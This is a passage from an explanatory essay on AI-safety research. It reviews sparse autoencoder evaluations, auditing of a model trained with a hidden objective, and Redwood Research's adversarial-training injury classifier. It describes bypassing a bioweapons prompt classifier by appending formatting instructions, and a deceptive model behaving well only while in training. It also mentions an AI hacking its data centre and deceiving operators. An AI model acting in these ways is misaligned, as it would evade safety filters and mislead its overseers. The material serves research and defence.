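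They also tested the rival explanation, that sparse probes had picked up accidental cues. They asked a language model to rank latents by relevance and dropped those that looked spurious. On two of the three datasets, this raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost on unfamiliar data. So most of the loss seemed to come from the latents themselves. This bears on the question Smith and colleagues had left open, because a better autoencoder might not have latents tied to one language.

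### Gains that disappeared against a better baseline

Several times during the project, autoencoders seemed to be ahead until the researchers improved the baseline. For example, the main experiments used only the last token, but a latent may fire earlier in the prompt. On 60 of the datasets, the researchers instead took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and sparse probes then beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The researchers then trained an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and let both sides choose between the last-token and whole-prompt approaches. The sparse probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

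Linear probes also found the dataset faults that sparse autoencoders had revealed. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, and when it disagreed with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset, the latent often seemed to be right. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and concluded from the majority vote that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. They later found that a linear probe picked out the mislabelled sentences too. In another dataset, a punctuation latent revealed that AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. The researchers made the same discovery by running a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

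The autoencoder kept part of its advantage in the grammar case. The single latent was considerably more accurate than the linear probe on the mislabelled sentences, but the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. The linear probe had presumably learned some of the labelling errors, while the autoencoder was trained without the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues also noted that public websites already describe the latents, and that latents split a classifier's evidence into several readable parts, whereas a linear probe has only one direction to inspect.

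Among eight sparse autoencoder designs from October 2023 to December 2024, including the DeepMind team's gated and JumpReLU designs, newer ones performed slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. This fits the team's later regret about measuring its progress by reconstruction and sparsity.

The researchers chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have put the sparse probes at a disadvantage if other layers represent a concept in fewer latents. They also acknowledged that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give only a mild advantage in probing. They described their work as one rigorously evaluated data point and not "a wholesale critique of the SAE paradigm".

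### Anthropic's small advantage

Anthropic's interpretability team had reported a more favourable result in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on either latents or raw activations to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the findings like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

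On prompts written by a language model, classifiers that used each latent's highest value across the prompt did as well as classifiers on raw activations, or slightly better. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better. The gap was largest when the researchers translated the test prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded them in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. On those prompts, the latent-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier on raw activations.

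Smith and colleagues had predicted this OOD advantage but failed to find it. Kantamneni and colleagues suggested two reasons why the results differ. Bricken and colleagues had used a single dataset, which might be one of the few that suit autoencoders, and their baseline was weak. They had treated raw activations the same way as latents, taking the highest value of each entry across all tokens. But a single entry of an activation usually means nothing by itself, so this mixes unrelated information, and it worked poorly when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it. A third possible reason is that the Anthropic autoencoder was trained on a great deal of extra biology text, since extra training on relevant data had also helped the DeepMind team's autoencoders.

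Bricken and colleagues also found that a latent for academic formatting, which fires on phrases such as "use 2000 words", pushed their classifier towards "harmless", because such phrases mostly came with harmless requests in the synthetic training data. When they added three such formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, almost all the prompts passed as harmless. The same additions also worked against the raw-activation classifier, and attacks that the researchers built by inspecting raw activations were far less effective. The autoencoder thus helped people find a weakness in a classifier that didn't use it, much as the question-mark latent did for the DeepMind team.

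They also trained a classifier on the part of each activation that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. This classifier performed about as well as the ones trained on latents or on whole activations. The team did not investigate why, but guessed that the training penalty had shrunk the latents' values and so left traces of every concept in the remainder.

### Steering towards a chosen concept

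A sparse autoencoder offers many candidate directions for steering, many with labels, so a person could in principle look up a concept and strengthen it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with other ways of getting a model to include a concept in its replies.

They sampled 500 concepts from the public labels of Gemma Scope latents and worked at two layers each of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. A language model generated 144 training examples per concept for the methods that needed labels. Another language model then rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (*C*), whether it followed the instruction (*I*) and whether it was fluent (*F*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

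score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

A reply with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore can't score well by forcing "baseball" into every sentence until the reply becomes incoherent. The researchers also tested how well each method could detect the concept in text. The table gives averages over both models and all layers.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
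|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained on labels for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
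| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

A latent chosen by its label detected concepts poorly, with an AUROC of 0.695. Much of the problem was the label, because choosing the latent from labelled examples instead raised the AUROC to 0.917, roughly level with a method that only counts words. The same change didn't improve steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the poor results were partly due to the labels, which language models had written and which tended to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. They also thanked Nanda for suggestions on choosing latents, so the test was not designed to make sparse autoencoders look bad.

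The linear probe outperformed autoencoders in the classification studies but was even worse than they were at steering. A direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it may not be the direction that makes a model produce the concept. Prompting the model worked better than nearly every steering method, though prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. Steering would be more useful where prompting doesn't work, for instance when researchers want to change a disposition that the model does not report.

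In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov then looked for latents that steer better. They distinguished latents that track a concept in the input from latents that promote it in the output. The second kind steered much better, even when latents of the first kind looked relevant. Automatic labels describe the texts on which a latent fires, so choosing latents by label tends to select the first kind.

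In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered what they called a partial rebuttal of Wu and colleagues. They replaced the latents' automatic labels with tags that users had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each latent to the tag whose posts it fired on most consistently, kept the 50 best matches that also passed a test like Arad and colleagues', and tuned the steering strength for each. In several subject areas, these latents scored about as high as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still lower than prompting. The result held at a layer they had not used to tune the method.

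The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier benchmark instead of running LoRA on their own concepts. Their prompting baseline improved with the new, simpler labels, and LoRA might well have improved too. They also kept only the concepts that some latent matched well, whereas someone who wants to steer a model usually starts with a concept, which may have no matching latent. Their experiment does show that Wu and colleagues' score understated what the best latents can do. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

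The DeepMind team had hoped that latents would be useful because they were readable. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each an automated interpretability score and a steering score on the *AxBench* scale. They then compared every pair of autoencoders to see whether the more interpretable one also steered better. The rank correlation was 0.298, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

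They then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's probabilities for its next token, which raised steering scores by about 52% over Arad and colleagues' method. Among these latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero, and in some cases it was negative. They measured interpretability with an automated score, which may miss things a careful reader would see. Still, the finding goes against the idea that making latents easier to interpret would also make them better for steering.

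Choosing which latents to steer with was still an open problem in August 2026. Experiments in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) showed that taking the latents with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour gives worse steering than the autoencoder can provide. Latents that point in nearly the same direction as a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, so adding them could help. The improvements of 2025 and 2026 have mostly come from better selection, often with labelled data. Needing labels removes some of the method's original appeal, since an autoencoder learns its latents without them, and the same labels could be used to train a steering direction instead.

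### Removing dangerous knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon, while leaving the rest of their knowledge intact. They measured success with the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test that stands in for such knowledge.

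By suppressing one readable biology latent, the researchers could make a model fail some biology questions with little effect on other subjects. Setting the latent to zero was ineffective, so they had to push it to negative values. To remove more of the knowledge, they had to suppress several latents at once, and the side effects were then at least as large as those of an existing method that retrains the model. They concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening on them would have to improve before the approach could compete.

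This failure is milder than the one in steering, because the method had a useful effect and fell short only when they scaled it up. Other researchers have kept working on it, in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (September 2026).

### Autoencoders made partly of random directions

All these studies test whether autoencoders help with a task, which leaves open whether they find a model's real concepts. Testing that requires data whose true concepts are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created such data for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference.

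They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. Under the superposition hypothesis, real models build their activations this way. They gave each autoencoder the correct settings, 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, which nobody can know for a real model. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

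In the more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to be true of concepts in real models. All four designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of their variance. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common.

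The two figures are compatible because, under the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 9% of directions account for nearly 60% of all activations. An autoencoder can therefore reach a good reconstruction score by learning these and approximating the rest, even though it misses most of the directions. This is a concern for safety uses, where the concept of interest, such as an intention to deceive, may be rare in the training text.

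In a second version, every direction was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, and the other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found three out of 3,200). Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's strict limit on active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. The 7–9% figure therefore covers JumpReLU, the design in Gemma Scope, but not sparse autoencoders in general. They expect real concepts to be harder still to recover, because real concepts tend to occur together, whereas the artificial directions were active independently of each other.

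They then compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones on real language models. In one version, they fixed each latent's output direction at a random value and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the weights that determine when a latent responds. In a third, the output directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. If autoencoders score well on the usual tests because they have learned the model's concepts, the restricted versions should score much worse.

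The third version performed almost as well as the ordinary autoencoders. Its explained variance was 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary ones. It matched or nearly matched them on automated interpretability, probing with a single latent, and editing facts in the model, such as changing which country Paris is in without changing the language spoken there. Probing scores may be high partly because an autoencoder has tens of thousands of latents, and some will line up with any given concept by chance.

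The third version is less random than it sounds, however, because training can still change it a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point may have turned by about 37 degrees, and over a third of its squared length can then come from training. The versions with fully fixed weights did worse, with explained variance of 0.58 and 0.60, and editing scores of about 0.6, compared with slightly over 0.7 for the ordinary autoencoder. The experiment therefore shows mainly that the standard tests don't distinguish a good autoencoder from a considerably worse one. Korznikov and colleagues drew the same limited conclusion and called their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate the method, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The result still weakens the earlier literature, because researchers had used these tests to decide which designs were better.

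### Looking for something unknown

The experiments so far mostly tested sparse autoencoders on known targets. Defenders of the method say its real use is finding things nobody has thought to look for, and the best evidence for that comes from Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would reward, even when users wouldn't want it. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model. Three found it, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

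The contest was a realistic and successful test of auditing. It is weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders, because the successful teams had access to both the training data and the model's internals, and the contest did not separate their effects. A fair test of autoencoders would give equally skilled teams the same access and let only some of them use an autoencoder.

Anthropic has also used sparse latents to trace how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. Ordinary autoencoders are hard to use for this because each latent typically combines very many neurons, each with its own non-linear response, so following one latent's effect through a layer soon becomes unmanageable. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) avoided this problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* by using transcoders, which let researchers read the connections between latents from the weights.

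Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, lets each latent contribute to the output of several later layers. Its researchers use it to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of which latents influenced which on a given prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported, for example, that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyming word before it wrote the line leading up to it. They also said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This work has no obvious baseline, since a linear probe doesn't produce a diagram. The researchers checked their graphs by changing the latents they had identified and seeing whether the output changed as predicted, but that doesn't show whether a simpler method would have led to the same explanation.

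Google DeepMind's own later work also aims at discovery. After the cutback, it released Gemma Scope 2, a larger set of tools than the first. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. That is about five times the data stored for the 2024 release. Google DeepMind said it wanted to help the wider safety community study problems that arise only in larger models, and illustrated the tools with a latent that responds to the language of online scams. According to InfoQ (2026), the tools are intended partly for finding discrepancies between a model's output and its internal state.

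A release of this kind is better evidence that sparse autoencoders save work than that they perform well. Training them takes a lot of compute, but once somebody has done it, anyone can search the latents with little effort and without first building a dataset for each concept. That is a sensible reason to supply them while doing little research to improve them, even if they don't beat a probe on tasks where somebody already has the data to train one.

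### Which uses have beaten a baseline by late 2026

The evidence for sparse autoencoders is weakest in detecting concepts that people can already label. Across more than 100 datasets, linear probes and similar methods have usually matched or beaten them, with narrow exceptions. One is Bricken and colleagues' result on translated prompts, though it may not hold up against a stronger baseline. Another is the work on personal information that the DeepMind team cited as a counterexample. Steering has improved since Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but prompting still works better when the goal is only to bring up a topic. Unlearning with autoencoders worked on a small scale but did not match retraining in Farrell and colleagues' experiments.

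Sparse autoencoders have had a few clear successes. Kantamneni and colleagues cited three studies. Karvonen and colleagues found that, when labelled data were scarce, suppressing latents stopped a model from writing regular expressions (a compact notation for text patterns) more effectively than the baselines did. In the other two studies, researchers used latents to find and remove bias in a classifier and to identify undesirable features that a model of human preferences had learned. Kantamneni and colleagues cautioned that each study examined a single example, with baselines of varying strength.

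Researchers have repeatedly used autoencoders to discover things that mattered, including the formatting cue in Anthropic's bioweapons data and the giveaway punctuation in two other datasets. Simpler methods could have found some of these, and in two cases researchers later used them to do so. But those researchers already knew the answer, so it is hard to say how often they would have found it with a probe alone.

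## Why did Redwood Research end its injury classifier project?

Unlike Google DeepMind's team, Redwood Research gave up only one project in 2022, its injury classifier. This was the organisation's first experimental project. Paul Christiano, who had led language-model alignment at OpenAI, proposed it, and about six people started on it in mid-2021.

### A filter that should never fail

Most research on making models behave well tries to improve their average behaviour. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) focuses on situations where the average is the wrong measure because a single failure could be catastrophic. Ordinary training can leave such failures uncorrected because they occur only on unusual inputs or are so rare that nobody sees one. A model that was deliberately hiding its intentions could exploit both gaps by misbehaving very rarely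 or by waiting until it could tell that it was no longer in training.

Adversarial training tries to close these gaps by repeatedly attacking the model to find failures and then retraining it on them. If the attacks cover every way the model can fail, retraining should remove those failures.

Redwood chose a test task with no real stakes. Its system read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which counted as a catastrophe if somebody in it got hurt. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but the researchers wanted something that untrained people could recognise and small models could handle fairly well, so that they could push reliability far beyond the usual level. Injury is also hard to define formally, as real catastrophes would be. Redwood thought success would be the first case of a deep-learning system avoiding a catastrophe of this kind with extremely high reliability. It also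 expected that it would have to invent techniques that might help with more powerful systems.

### How the system worked

The generator, which proposed sentences, was an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters that the team had trained further on fan fiction. A much smaller model, the classifier, read the three-sentence prompt and a proposed sentence, and estimated the probability that the sentence introduced an injury. The team then left the generator unchanged and worked only on the classifier.

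The classifier learned from snippets (a prompt plus a proposed sentence) that contractors had labelled. Redwood counted a sentence as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a person or animal, or showed that an existing one was worse than the prompt suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted. If a contractor was unsure, the team treated the snippet as injurious in training. Because injuries are rare in ordinary story text, the researchers searched the archive for likely passages, such as those containing "sliced" near a word for a weapon and no word for food. The training set had 166,210 snippets, a tenth of them injurious.

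The system sampled sentences from the generator until the classifier's estimate of the chance that one contained an injury was below a threshold. A lower threshold lets through fewer injuries but also discards more harmless sentences, and the remaining ones may be dull. The team therefore asked contractors to compare pairs of sentences, and chose the lowest threshold at which filtered sentences were still nearly as good as unfiltered ones. This threshold was about 0.2%.

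The classifier rejected more than half of what the generator proposed, but raters still preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. A story can continue in many ways, so there is nearly always another acceptable sentence. Ziegler and colleagues did not expect that every important task could be filtered this heavily with so little loss of quality.

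The team then attacked its own classifier in three rounds. First, contractors wrote 1,492 snippets that they considered injurious but that the classifier scored below 0.05. Next, the team used GPT-3 to paraphrase these, which produced another 12,514. In the last round, contractors used two tools to rewrite existing injurious snippets, adding 4,904 more. One tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. The other offered replacements for any word the contractor clicked on, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

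Contractors could change the fourth sentence as well as the prompt, even to text the generator would rarely write. Redwood allowed this partly because it was easier, but mainly because it expected that a powerful misaligned system might one day look for ways around the filter. It wanted to find every weakness in the classifier, including those the current generator would never expose.

### What adversarial training changed

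The researchers trained four classifiers on the same number of snippets to separate the effects of the three rounds of attacks. They trained the baseline only on ordinary story data, and for each successive classifier they replaced some of that data with snippets from one more round. They tested all four on 100,033 new snippets, of which contractors had labelled 2,447 (2.4%) injurious.

Counting the injuries that got through would give a misleading failure rate. When a prompt leads naturally to violence, the classifier rejects most of its completions, so few of them survive to be counted, but the real system would keep drawing until it found one that passed. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to such prompts:

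failure rate = Σ *w*·*c* / Σ *w*, with *w* = 1/*p*

The sums are over the snippets that the classifier accepted. Here *c* is 1 if contractors labelled the snippet injurious and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the share of 100 fresh completions of the same prompt that the classifier accepted. If the classifier accepts only one in ten completions of a prompt, that prompt therefore counts ten times.

| Classifier | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Estimated failure rate (95% interval) |
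|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) |
| With contractors' own examples | 3 | 0.0049% (0 to 0.0100%) |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 0.0034% (0 to 0.0080%) |
| With tool-assisted rewrites added | 2 | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) |

The baseline classifier cut the rate of injuries from 2.4% without a filter to 0.003%, a factor of about 800, before any adversarial training. This reduction, the paper's most impressive result, came from ordinary training and a very strict threshold. The three rounds of attacks made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, but the test could hardly have detected one, because the classifiers differed by a single missed sentence and every confidence interval extends to zero.

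The researchers also thought that only one of the four different sentences that slipped through clearly described an injury. In another, a character tells a friend that he "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which might mean the friend had been hurt, ill or drunk. At this level of reliability, whether the remaining sentences counted as failures depended partly on how people read them.

Adversarial training did make the classifier harder to attack. Contractors using the tools needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tools, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier also caught most of the attacks contractors had written against earlier versions. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on those versions, which suggests that training had fixed some weaknesses without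 introducing new ones.

The failures that remained seemed somewhat milder. For the NeurIPS version of the paper, one researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier they had fooled. The worst attack on the baseline was about a character who had lost a hand, while the worst on the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died earlier. This is weak evidence because it rests on one person's judgement of a few dozen snippets.

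Doubling the time an attacker needed to find a failure was a small gain, because the researchers ultimately wanted failures to be infeasible to find. At 26 minutes per failure, one contractor could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day.

The evidence for the tools also weakened as the team tested them more carefully. In an informal trial for an earlier version of the paper, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tools and only one in three and a half hours without them, a tenfold difference. Ziegler and colleagues dropped the tenfold claim in the conference version and reported a larger comparison, in which the tools made contractors about 1.5 times as fast against the baseline and 1.7 times as fast against the final classifier.

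### The follow-up of September 2022

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published in September 2022, reported some quick experiments that made the results look worse and retracted the upbeat tone of the first announcement. The researchers first tested whether the classifier had learned its adversarial examples at all, using a threshold of 0.5 so that it only had to decide whether an injury was more likely than not. It classified over 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set as harmless, although contractors had labelled 79% of those in the training set injurious.

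The paper gives lower shares, 62% for the training set and 67% for the validation set. The 79% may include snippets that contractors had marked as unsure. On either count, the classifier still scored nearly every new rewrite as probably harmless after training on thousands of them. This is compatible with its improved resistance to attack, because a score of 1% is enough to reject a sentence under the strict threshold. Training could have raised the scores of suspicious-looking snippets from 0.1% to 1% without teaching the classifier to recognise the injuries in them. Redwood blamed the size of its models, which it thought were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

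In the second experiment, the classifier missed an obvious violent death. Using the rewriting tools, a Redwood researcher took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's "eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, below even the strict threshold. The rest of the sentence is a garbled list that includes patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The researcher produced it by replacing many of the words several times. The generator would almost never write such a sentence, so the example is weak evidence of how the classifier handles ordinary stories. But it mattered because the project was concerned with worst-case failures.

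One reader found that GPT-3 flagged the injury when asked to check the passage sentence by sentence. Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, since its researcher had written the passage to fool one particular classifier. To compare the two models fairly, someone would have to attack GPT-3 with the same tools and measure how long it took to find a failure.

Redwood said the tools made contractors about twice as fast at finding weak examples. It guessed that the speedup would be much larger for blatant ones, but hadn't measured it.

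### What the team thought had gone wrong

Redwood offered three explanations and labelled them informed speculation, since it had not tested any of them.

The first problem was that the classifier had trained on the wrong failures. Contractors had instructions to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, and the easiest way to do that was to write snippets that barely counted as injurious. In one typical example, a character says somebody made "it" look easy yesterday, and the reader learns only from the prompt that "it" is slitting a throat. The classifier saw thousands of hints like this and few explicit deaths, so it is not very surprising that an explicit death got past it. Redwood thought it should have rewarded contractors for making the injuries as blatant as possible.

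The team had also updated the classifier too rarely. It made only one update while contractors were working with the final tools, so contractors could keep using any trick that worked. Surge, the company that supplied many of the contractors, described some of these tricks in its own post. More frequent retraining might have taught the classifier to resist each trick and pushed contractors to look for others.

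This explanation also undermines the paper's main positive result. Redwood suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of its contractors' attacks and to rate anything written that way as riskier. If so, the increase from 13 minutes to 26 partly measures how well the classifier had learned the habits of one group of people. The increase without tools, from 20 minutes to 44, could have the same cause, because the classifier had trained on contractors' unaided attacks too. A better test would have used attackers with different methods. The only such evidence is the exploding-eyes passage, written by a researcher who, unlike the contractors, was looking for the most blatant failure he could find.

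The third explanation was that the task was a poor test of alignment. The classifier could fail because it didn't understand a sentence, and a bigger model would have understood more sentences. The failure rate would then have fallen without researchers learning much about alignment, which is about models that understand what people want and do something else. Redwood worries about catastrophes that take skill to cause, such as an AI breaking into the data centre it runs in and feeding its operators false information. A model able to do this could easily refrain, so incompetence wouldn't be the cause.

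Redwood suggested two changes to the task that would have made failures less likely to come from a lack of ability. It could have counted only vividly described injuries, and it could have trained the generator itself to avoid them instead of filtering its output. A model too weak to describe an injury would then almost never fail, and a model that did fail would know how to describe injuries, so it should be able to learn to avoid them.

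The first two explanations concern execution problems that the team could have fixed with the same generator, task and contractors. The third means that even a flawless run would have measured partly the wrong thing. When a reader asked why Redwood was not continuing with the improvements it had listed, the main reason given in reply was that the team thought it could learn faster on simple toy problems for now. Another was that the changes, particularly the new task definition and the training of the generator, would basically mean starting over anyway.

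Critics outside Redwood were harsher in March 2023. They called the failure unsurprising, since hundreds or thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend image classifiers against attack, with little success. Even when attacks changed an image almost imperceptibly, the best defence on a standard benchmark was right less than half the time. Redwood had let its attackers write anything they liked, which is harder to defend against. The critics thought a more thorough literature search, or a conversation with specialists, might have saved much of the time and money.

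An academic who had advised Redwood replied that one can tell such a story about any ambitious project that fails, and that people had warned him against many of his most successful projects. He still thought Redwood had made a mistake by taking on two hard problems at once, unrestricted attackers and a kind of failure that only people could judge. Redwood cared mainly about the first and had included the second rather arbitrarily.

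The more useful criticism seems to be that the project relied on human labels. Only people could say what counted as an injury, so Redwood needed contractors to label every example, and each cycle of attack and retraining was slow. This is probably part of why Redwood updated the classifier so rarely.

### What stopped, and what became of adversarial training

In its September post, Redwood said it was ending work on the injury classifier. It still called adversarial training one of the most promising ways to prevent rare catastrophic failures, and moved to simpler tasks where a program could check for failure automatically. Attackers could still use any input, but the researchers no longer had to wait for labels.

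The researchers hoped to learn which search methods find failures in language models, whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones, how often a model needs updating, and whether there is a simple form of "relaxed" adversarial training. In the relaxed version, the attacker can describe a class of situations in which the model would fail, without having to produce an input that makes it fail. This would help if, for example, an attacker could tell from a model's weights that it misbehaves only on inputs with some rare mathematical property, but could not produce such an input.

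Redwood had made its largest cut to the project's staff earlier, while its leaders believed the project was succeeding. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders and a co-author of the paper, recalled that all of its technical staff worked on the classifier for roughly the first six months, and only four people after that. In late 2021 the leadership decided that the project had gone "pretty well" and split Redwood between adversarial training and interpretability. Shlegeris now thinks that judgement was premature. By the time of the September post, there were few people left to move.

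Redwood apparently left most of the research direction within about six months of announcing the end of the project. Ryan Greenblatt, who joined around the end of 2021, worked for a time on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, which he says "didn't go anywhere". The adviser said that Redwood tried a number of simpler tasks after the paper. But the critics who wrote in March 2023 understood that the work on adversarial training had been "largely canned", and they had shown Redwood a draft before publishing.

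Shlegeris's main regret is that Redwood started with too large a project. He wishes it had assumed that its first paper of this kind would go badly and had begun with a one-month project, so that a failure would have taken up little time. He also thinks Redwood should have published sooner.

By 2025, developers were using adversarial training in practice, attacking and retraining classifiers that stop chatbots from answering dangerous questions, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Language models wrote many of the attacks, work that Redwood had paid contractors to do. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez of Anthropic whether Redwood's paper had helped with this work, and learned that it had little or no influence. He attributes this partly to Redwood's artificial definition of failure and to its view of language models as story writers, which it held a year before ChatGPT, when few people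 used them to answer questions.

### The retreat from interpretability

Redwood's interpretability work, the other half of the 2021 split, lasted about a year. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had shared unpublished work on "circuits", small sets of a network's components that together carry out some behaviour, and Redwood set out to find more of them. Shlegeris says he was drawn to the subject partly because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, which he now thinks is far from the most useful skill for it. The best-known result was an account of how a language model identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Shlegeris had encouraged the researcher who led that work to find the biggest circuit yet.

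Redwood's own method for checking such explanations, causal scrubbing, helped change its mind. The method scores a proposed explanation of what a network is doing. Roughly, it replaces parts of the network's internal activity with activity from other inputs, wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. When the team applied it to explanations published by various researchers, the scores were much lower than expected. Greenblatt says the papers had given him the impression that people understood these models better than they did, though he allows that Redwood may not have read them carefully enough.

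Greenblatt's experiments, most of which Redwood never published, pointed to the same conclusion. He tried to explain how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word, a task he had not picked for looking easy. The choice accounts for a relatively large part of such a model's errors, and it depends on almost anything in the text that hints at the present or the past. He split the calculation into the effects of single words, then of combinations of two, three or more, and read a great deal of web text to see what each part did.

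He found many small rules, some of which corrected others. One gave extra weight to capitalized words. He couldn't find a simple way to write them all down, or any way to reproduce the model's predictions except by training another model.

He concluded from this that researchers in the field tended to choose behaviours that were easy to explain and then show that some mechanism contributed to them, without asking how much of the behaviour it accounted for, even though it could be one of many.

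Shlegeris and Greenblatt also suspect the difficulty may be fundamental. Biologists can think in terms of proteins because the parts of a protein interact far more strongly with each other than with anything else in the cell. A neural network may have no such natural units above the level of individual arithmetic operations, in which case any simpler description would leave out a lot. They can't rule out that training produces such units anyway, and Greenblatt notes that his evidence comes from very small models. He thinks larger models are mostly no easier to understand, though they are in some ways.

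Redwood made the decision in about December 2022, in the middle of a large training programme it was running for people new to this research. Shlegeris and Greenblatt had already become pessimistic before the programme began. During a week's break, Shlegeris asked himself whether the work still deserved so much of Redwood's effort. The team then listed problems that nobody could solve without looking inside a model. For most of them, the sensible first project did not involve the kind of explanations the team had been producing, and there was usually an easier approach.

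In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for problems where access to a model's internals should beat methods that only observe its behaviour, and it planned to try the simplest method first. But when it worked on detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), it started with complicated methods derived from causal scrubbing and took too long to discover that simple baselines did better. Simple methods also worked best in its next project, a set of tests for catching models that tamper with the measurements people use to judge them. The DeepMind team learned a similar lesson from its harmful-intent experiment two years later. By the end of 2023, Redwood was mainly working on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers.

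Shlegeris now says Redwood should not have done interpretability at all, and should have spent the time working out what a company should do if it had to make a powerful AI safe immediately. Greenblatt finds that position reasonable but attributes many of the mistakes to poor research habits, such as not knowing when to give up on an idea. He also wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected and now takes on too few projects that would matter a great deal if they worked.

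## Why did MIRI scale back the research it began in 2017?

MIRI kept secret most of the research it cut back in December 2020, so the public evidence consists almost entirely of its leaders' reports on their own progress, whereas Google DeepMind and Redwood published experiments that outsiders could examine. MIRI's leaders wrote several of these reports between 2017 and 2020, and the last was far more pessimistic than the one before it.

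### What the new research was for

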